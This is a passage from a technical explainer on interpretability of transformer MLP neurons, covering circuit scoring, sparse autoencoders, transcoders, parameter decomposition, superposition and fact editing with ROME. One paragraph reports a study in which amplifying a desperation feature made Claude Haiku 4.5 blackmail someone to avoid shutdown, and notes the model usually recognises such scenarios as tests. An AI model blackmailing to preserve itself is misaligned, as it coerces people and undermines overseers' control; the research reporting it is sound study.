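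They scored a circuit in two ways. Faithfulness measures how much of the logit difference remains when every component outside the circuit takes its average value. Completeness measures how much remains when the components inside the circuit take their average values instead, so it should be low, despite its name. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 when every component takes its average value. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves 1.2, its completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05.

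Testing every group of neurons would take far too long, so they ranked neurons by each one's estimated effect. The standard estimate, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the singular sentence to its value on the plural one, and averages the gradient of the logit difference along the way. This took ten backward passes, and the results can be noisy.

RelP needs only one backward pass. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants, fixed at their values on the current input, and multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the resulting gradient. Gated layers need a correction because, even with the nonlinearity held constant, a gated neuron's activation is a product of two scores that both depend on x. Multiplying the input by the gradient therefore counts the activation twice. For the earlier example neuron, with an activation of −1.76,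 the uncorrected method would give −3.52. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the contributions add up correctly. Arora and colleagues used these simplifications only to rank neurons, and ran the final tests on the original model.

With Integrated Gradients, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, activation circuits were about as small as the sparse autoencoder ones. About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Activations also had an advantage over MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in tests that set the removed neurons to zero.

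The 200 neurons account only for the choice between singular and plural in these patterns, which is much less than everything the model needs to continue the sentence. The measure compares two forms of one verb, so a neuron that helps the model to expect a verb, without favouring either form, doesn't affect the measure. Setting the other neurons to their averages may also preserve whatever the test sentences have in common.

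A circuit also has many more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Their example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues used tracing to find 257 neurons with large contributions. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name capitals of other states.

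Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions of this type. This is good evidence that some neurons have a readable function that the model relies on. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers chose the 23 partly for their meaningful descriptions and left the other 234 out of their explanation.

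### How many functions does a typical neuron have?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. He estimates that about 7% have two related functions and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with a simple function during training and then repeatedly extends it to neighbouring cases. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and would seem unrelated to it without the intermediate step.

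Cammarata also went back to InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. He blames its confusing late layers on faults in the architecture, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

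Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than grouping its inputs by topic. They treated contexts with similar connections as one mode. They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. Some neurons are polysemantic by this standard too. For instance, one Colorado neuron has a rare tornado mode.

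Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. If the loss were initially 2, this would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. That is a small effect for such a large cut, though the average could hide a few predictions that became much worse.

They then had AI agents run experiments and write a description of each neuron. A judge that saw only the description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. If a neuron fires only on Colorado, the description "names of American states" might be good enough to pick out its passages. A judge with 95% accuracy would also be poor at searching for rare events. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge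 is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, a million passages would produce 950 correct detections and 49,950 false alarms.

Simulation is a more demanding test. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, and this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. If 80% of the damage were repairable, that would be 58% of the total. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are much stronger than those from 2023, and they show that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

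### How thresholds change the answer

All these percentages depend on how strong an activation must be before it counts. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Ignoring the activations in between is reasonable for explaining most of a neuron's effect, but it also removes many of the cases in which the neuron's behaviour looks least consistent.

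A fixed percentile also captures a different share of each neuron's activity. In a recording of a million tokens, the top 3% is always 30,000 tokens. If a neuron fires clearly on only 1,000 tokens, the 30,000 include 29,000 on which it barely fires, while if it fires on 200,000, they leave out most of its activity. An alternative is to keep every activation above some fraction of the neuron's maximum, but then one extreme value can set the threshold.

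Cammarata acknowledges that these choices affect the results. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, though more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, so lowering the threshold brings in more related topics. When he looked more closely at small samples of strong activations, he put the share without an arbitrary mixture at about 97%. He considers any single score a rough indication and says he restored one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

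But a neuron's weaker activations can correspond to a different concept from its strongest ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept are consistently polysemantic, with different concepts producing activations in separate ranges that barely overlap. If so, a study of only the strongest range could find one function and miss another at a moderate level. Ablating only the moderate range would test whether later layers use it, and therefore how much the omission matters.

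The definition of "one job" matters just as much. Related idioms in two languages could count as one function or two, and so could the two people named John. The count can also be wrong in either direction. One tool that examined only the preceding text reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, which was often detecting that the next word was "boat". But an investigator who keeps looking for a common theme can nearly always find one. If people labelled neurons and random directions without knowing which was which, the results would help to show how much of the 90% comes from the neurons and how much from the search for a theme.

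### Counting neurons across 23 models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token goes through the same MLP layers, and six were mixtures of experts.

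Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
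| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A "sparse" explanation can still involve many neurons. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, explaining a single prediction to this accuracy would involve 286,000 of them. However, that model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest one, so the number of neurons in use grows more slowly than the model. Some of the increase may also come from setting the allowed error as a fixed percentage of the loss, which makes the test stricter for a better model. For example, 2.9% of a loss of 3 is 0.087, while 2.9% of a loss of 2 is 0.058.

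This result is compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues explained one contrast in one kind of sentence, whereas inneratom-ai required the model to keep nearly all of its ability to predict ordinary text. It is also compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since a model could use many neurons that each have a single function.

The count does affect the headline figure from Tigges and colleagues. Their model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. In each layer, they kept 320 (7.8%) of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose for a token. inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget, which is still sparse.

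In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron can look selective because the router determines which tokens its expert receives. A neuron in an expert that mostly gets sports text will have its strongest activations on sports text, even if the neuron is not selective. In two of these models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups as within the router's. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens.

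inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. The objection also doesn't apply to Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model.

### What a good description would leave unexplained

Some researchers object more to the conclusion than to the numbers. The news article on Cammarata's essay, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

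Hilton's objection can be valid even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons. A list of what each neuron does doesn't by itself explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer, just as a list of a program's instructions doesn't explain its algorithm. Readable neurons would make that explanation easier to build, because researchers could check each part of it against the original model.

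Others accept more of the case. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would create too much interference. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but focuses on the choice of prompts, since interpretability was supposed to reveal problematic behaviour before it appeared in unexpected situations. A low average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence that a method can do this, because a function that matters once in a million tokens would hardly affect the average, and a description based on common text could easily omit it.

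Practical tests avoid some of the argument over counting. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their J-lens readouts, without extra training or labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' write vectors to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods.

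## Splitting the layer into learned features

After the poor results with neurons in 2023, many researchers began training a second network to find better units. That network learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions chosen so that each activation vector the layer produces is roughly the sum of a few of them. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, which makes sense only if the model has more features than neurons.

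### How many features can fit

Superposition relies on nearly orthogonal directions, so its capacity depends on how much those directions overlap. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d. At d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B's residual stream, the typical size is about 0.016.

Suppose a model gives a million features random directions in this 4096-dimensional space, and 40 of them are active at strength 1. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the stream. Each other active feature shifts the reading by about 0.016. These errors are independent, so their sum grows with the square root of their number and comes to about √(40/4096), or 0.10. An active feature therefore reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, give or take 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the layer would wrongly detect one of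 the million features about once every five tokens.

With 400 active features, the noise would be 0.31, and the same threshold would produce about 55,000 false detections per token. Capacity therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist.

The argument took hold in the field with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x and then recover it:

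h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and a two-dimensional h, the solution depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network represented the two most important features on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% zeros it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and a negative bias can remove the positive ones.

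This experiment is about storage. There is no nonlinearity on h, so h resembles the residual stream more than a set of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute absolute values in superposition, which is closer to what an MLP layer does. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic thought a real MLP layer probably also had more features than neurons, so they split its activations into more parts than it had neurons.

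### Sparse autoencoders

They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation vector a as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and f lists how strongly each feature is present. The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, and the other term penalises using many features at once. Researchers usually fix the columns at length one, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

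The researcher chooses the dictionary size K and the penalty strength λ. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries of f, so the researcher chooses k instead of λ.

For example, a dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild a = (3, 4) exactly from the first two directions, at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ with two directions and 5λ with one, so training favours the single direction if the combination is common enough to justify its own dictionary entry. The penalty falls by the same amount whether the model treats the combination as one thing or as two things that often occur together, which leads to several of the failures described below.

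### Transcoders

An SAE trained on post-activations describes the state of the layer but not how the input produced it. A transcoder instead learns to imitate the layer's function. It takes the layer's input x and predicts its output:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

loss = ‖MLP(x) − W_dec f − b_dec‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K)

This has the same form as a plain MLP layer, but with many more hidden units, few of which are active on any token. Each feature has a read vector and a write vector in the residual stream. The dot product of one feature's write vector with a later feature's read vector gives the direct connection between them, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

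One drawback is that a model may build up the same feature over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer would then learn several copies of it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder to avoid this. Each feature reads from one layer but has a separate write vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is then a sum over all the features up to that depth:

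ŷ_ℓ = W_dec(1→ℓ) f₁ + W_dec(2→ℓ) f₂ + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

Here f₁ is the list of all feature activations at layer 1, and so on. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty uses tanh, which flattens out for large values, so it is closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the modified model is still a poor substitute for the original.

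To study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the errors supply whatever the transcoder missed. They therefore test the explanation by changing features and checking whether later features respond as predicted. They report that these usually do, with some deviations.

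Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter, and these promote a "say DAG" feature. "National" seems to have very little effect. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method does not explain.

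### Factorising the activations

A dictionary doesn't need an encoder network or more features than neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) put the post-activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY, where every entry of Y is at least zero

Each column of Z is a feature, expressed as a combination of a few neurons. Each row of Y gives the strength of one feature on every token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only Y must be nonnegative. Z can have entries of either sign, which is necessary in a gated layer because activations there can be negative. The fitting procedure alternates between improving Z with Y fixed and improving Y with Z fixed.

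For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, and their activations are (2, 2, 0) on one token, (0, 3, 3) on a second and (2, 5, 3) on a third. Each of these is exactly a weighted sum of two features, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with weights (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Neuron 2 is part of both features, so it might look polysemantic on its own, but there is no superposition because there are fewer features than neurons.

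In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than SAE features did. The researcher still has to choose the number of features, and too few will merge distinct features while too many will split single ones. The factorisation also may not be unique, so different starting points can give different features. Checking which features recur is therefore worthwhile.

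### Splitting the weights

The methods above describe activations, and their features don't correspond to particular weights in the model. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for components that are as simple as possible and sum to the original weights, with only a few of them mattering on any given input.

The AI company Goodfire extended this to a small language model with a method called VPD, which Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

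W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent reads along one direction v and writes along another direction u. A second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1, and trains the whole system to keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged. The lower g is, the more of the subcomponent VPD can remove, from none of it when g is 1 to all of it when g is 0.

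Deleting any combination of the unimportant subcomponents must leave the output unchanged. This matters when two subcomponents cancel each other out, because deleting both changes nothing but deleting only one changes the output. VPD therefore has to count both as important, whereas a test that deleted all the unimportant subcomponents together could miss them. VPD tests random combinations as well as the most damaging ones it can find by gradient ascent. Three further penalties keep the total importance low, discourage subcomponents from being important too often, and keep Δ small.

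Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token position. These figures cover attention as well as the MLP layers. Braun and colleagues also used their understanding of some subcomponents to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

The requirement that any combination can be removed is only partly met. A search for damaging combinations moved the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but that doesn't settle how much robustness is enough.

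### Scoring a decomposition

The basic scores are reconstruction error and the average number of active features per token, called L0. Each is easy to improve by letting the other get worse, so a fair comparison plots one against the other. A more useful test inserts the reconstruction into the model and measures how much worse the model's predictions of text become.

Papers often report this as "loss recovered", where deleting the component scores 0% and the original model scores 100%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objects that this scale hides serious damage, because small improvements in loss take a lot of compute once a model is good. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

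Braun and colleagues report the damage in these terms for VPD. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
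| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

If deleting everything gave a loss of 8, the fourth row would score about 95% for loss recovered, but it recovers only 11% of the training compute. An SAE with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4. VPD's result is better than this comparison suggests because it covers the whole model, but that model and GPT-4 differ enormously in size.

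Researchers need to score interpretability separately, for example with intruder detection, in which a judge tries to pick out the one passage that doesn't activate a feature from several that do. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder features once Braun and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. A good score shows that the passages have something in common, but not that the model uses the feature. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that look interpretable.

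Descriptions of features can be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report two features in one model that both fired on green-related text and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect on that answer. The second feature turned out to concern hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the hex value of green.

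They then gave a language model ten groups of such lookalikes and asked which feature would affect a particular answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 from the passages alone and 0.446 with the promoted words added. The score improved to 0.355 when they added a list of the later features that each one feeds. With only the usual descriptions, the model was slightly better than guessing at telling these features apart, though the researchers had picked the groups because their members looked alike.

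### Feature splitting and absorption

When a researcher enlarges a dictionary, a broad feature often breaks into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A large enough dictionary could in principle give every training example its own feature, which would be perfectly sparse but explain nothing. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore poor evidence of how many features the model has.

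Chanin and colleagues described a related failure, called absorption, in 2024. An SAE may have a feature that seems to detect words starting with S but does not activate on "short". This happens because another feature, specific to "short", has a direction that already includes the information about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty in the SAE loss encourages specific features to absorb part of broader ones. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two orthogonal directions, each at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each adds 2λ to the loss, while a single feature halfway between them, at strength √2, reconstructs the same vector and adds only 1.41λ. The broad "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short", an exception that its description doesn't mention. This is particularly bad for monitoring, because a detector for harmful requests could miss the ones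 that have their own feature.

VPD should resist splitting because its decomposition must still work when subcomponents marked unimportant are partly restored. If it split one mechanism into many overlapping versions, restoring several of them would make the output too large. Braun and colleagues tested this by allowing between half and four times their usual number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed roughly flat, while transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew. But VPD may separate too little. A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that it would have trouble telling apart circuits in the same layer that are active on every token.

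SAEs and transcoders also assume that a feature is a direction and that length along it measures the feature's strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths, and found two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. These results show that a successful steering experiment doesn't establish what a direction means at other strengths or when combined with others. They don't show that a model's ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately.

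### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

Even a perfect dictionary might be unnecessary for MLP neurons, because their features may not be in superposition. Linsefors expects superposition only in the residual stream. She limits this claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

The interference that concerns Linsefors could build up from layer to layer. If every layer added independent noise of 0.1 to a reading, the total after 25 layers would be 0.5, the threshold in the earlier example. *Circuits in Superposition 2* traces the main error in its construction to active circuits leaking into inactive ones, a problem that becomes serious from the second layer onwards. A network could use some neurons to clean up the noise, but she thinks this probably isn't worth the neurons it would use.

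She also argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, all writing to the same 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons per coordinate. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, their output directions could not all be orthogonal. Anthropic's work on interference weights, which are unwanted connections between features that share a space, also describes features as packed more densely in the stream than at the output of an MLP layer.

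Her remaining reason is that VPD found fewer subcomponents than there are neurons, even though it allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons but only 9,972 subcomponents in use, including those in attention. In layer 1, 386 of the 848 subcomponents in use belong to the attention matrices, which leaves about 460 for the two MLP matrices, although the layer has 3,072 neurons.

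This is the most direct evidence she has, but it comes from one small model. The subcomponents that VPD identifies as important recover only about a tenth of the training compute, so the count could miss many rare or weak functions. A low count also wouldn't show that each neuron has one function, since a small set of features could be spread across many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses this distinction.

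An older result suggests the opposite. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained language models with the softmax linear unit, an activation function designed to discourage superposition in neurons. The share of neurons for which people could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. At first these models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, as one would expect if superposition had been useful, though the new function could also have hurt performance for unrelated reasons. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but the researchers suspected that it also allowed some superposition through small activations.

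### Can neurons compute in superposition?

In theory, a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a network that takes m features, few of them active at once, and computes for every pair whether both are present. They construct a one-layer MLP that does this approximately with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100. The construction works even if the input features are in superposition.

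*Circuits in Superposition* generalises this to many small networks packed into one large one. If only a few of them run at a time, the number that fit grows roughly with the number of weights in the large network, not the number of neurons. Both results show what well-chosen weights could do, but not whether training finds such weights.

The evidence from training is mixed. One small network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared and the network learned only half the functions. When the loss is the fourth power of the error instead of the square, the network learns all 100 about equally well, using five to seven shared neurons for each. Whether superposition appears can therefore depend on how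 heavily the loss penalises large errors, and language models train on neither of these losses.

Training doesn't always produce the theoretical design either. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the task of pairs and found dense circuits that spread the computation across the neurons. In *Computation in Superposition*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames partly used the predicted mechanism, but some of its neurons worked without superposition.

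All of these toy models have a single hidden layer, so they avoid the build-up of noise that Linsefors considers decisive. They show that neurons can compute in superposition, but they don't refute her prediction that neurons in a deep language model mostly don't. For a convincing example, Cammarata would need to see later neurons read a feature back out of the unrelated neurons that store it. He and Olah once thought an image model did this with a car feature stored across dog neurons. He now says that nothing in the model reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found harmful interference between features in a trained one-layer transformer. But they define interference as passing through the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects it.

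Models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but this isn't conclusive, because one neuron could help store many facts. A million facts, each with a million possible answers, contain about 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in 2024, storing them takes about 10 million parameters. One gated neuron in Llama 3 8B has 12,288 parameters, so about 800 neurons would have enough to store them all.

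*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a layer without training. The number of parameters needed to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Each neuron helps store many facts. Whether this is superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a separate feature or as a combination of fewer features.

### What learned features still offer

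Dictionaries have lost some of the advantages that first justified them. Circuits of neurons can now be about as small as circuits of SAE features. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, SAEs steered models less well than prompting and detected concepts less well than simple methods that use labelled data. VPD also had a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders when each used its standard training loss, although Braun and colleagues found no clear lead when they matched the losses.

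The clearest remaining advantage of a dictionary is that it can describe parts of a model that have no neurons. The residual stream, for example, has no natural axes, so finding out what it contains at a given depth requires learned directions or labelled examples. VPD can also split an attention computation that is spread over several heads. A single dictionary can cover two models, which helps in comparing them.

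Cross-layer transcoders also give shorter explanations. About a hundred of their features are active at each token, whereas inneratom-ai found that even the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 14,000 neurons per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of the original. This comparison favours the transcoder, whose explanations are shorter partly because they leave things out. On its test, it matches the original model's next token only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues say that separate transcoders for each layer, or even plain neurons, can give useful results with the rest of their method.

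Learned features also help researchers find candidates to test. Anthropic's researchers looked for features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Several features had similar descriptions, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers amplified it. It was also the only one whose connections to later features suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Checking these connections should also work for any other component that writes a vector to the residual stream, including a single neuron.

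## Finding where a fact is stored

In this research, a fact usually has three parts: a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an answer (Seattle). A model could have separate features for the tower and the city without connecting them, so explaining how it recalls the fact means finding the step that leads from one to the other. MLP layers are the obvious place to look because, if they are key-value memories, the subject could act as the key and the answer as the value.

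### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method for finding that step. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the model's internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
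3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the model continue from there.

The effect of the vector is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the second run to the third. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers that probability from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a vector raised it to 0.6, that would recover (0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 65%, of the probability lost to the noise.

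Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

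But a clean vector can restore the answer without containing it. If the vector only identifies the Space Needle, later layers can still look up the city. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLP layers in between do the lookup. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers retrieve the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

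The method is less precise about individual layers. Researchers usually restore MLP outputs from five or ten adjacent layers at once, so a peak at one layer reflects the effect of restoring the whole range.

### Writing one fact into W_down

Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats W_down as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the layer's vector of post-activations, and the value is the output W_down k.

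Let W be W_down, let the columns of K be the keys already in use, and let the columns of V be their values. We assume that training has made W the least-squares solution to WK ≈ V, so that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The edit replaces W with the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*, where k\* is the subject's key and v\* is the new value.

Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives

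ŴKKᵀ − VKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ

where Λ is a vector of unknown multipliers. Writing C for KKᵀ and replacing VKᵀ with WC gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes the multipliers:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change to W is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The column is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one, and the row determines which keys trigger that difference.

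For example, a layer might have two neurons, with k\* = (1, 1), a current output Wk\* of (1, 0) and a new value of (0, 1). If C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, meaning that neuron 1 is usually more active than neuron 2, then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and Λ = (−0.8, 0.8). The edit adds (−0.2, 0.2) to neuron 1's write vector and (−0.8, 0.8) to neuron 2's. Most of the change is in neuron 2, which is less active, so it disturbs less of the model's other output.

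C is computed from post-activations on a sample of Wikipedia text, without subtracting the mean. The key is the post-activation vector at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random prefixes placed before the subject. Gradient descent finds v\*, an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Because v\* is optimised to produce the new answer, a successful edit doesn't show that the old answer was stored in the same layer.

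Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts to which the model initially assigned a low probability. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the last shows how often it kept the correct answer for similar subjects.

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unharmed |
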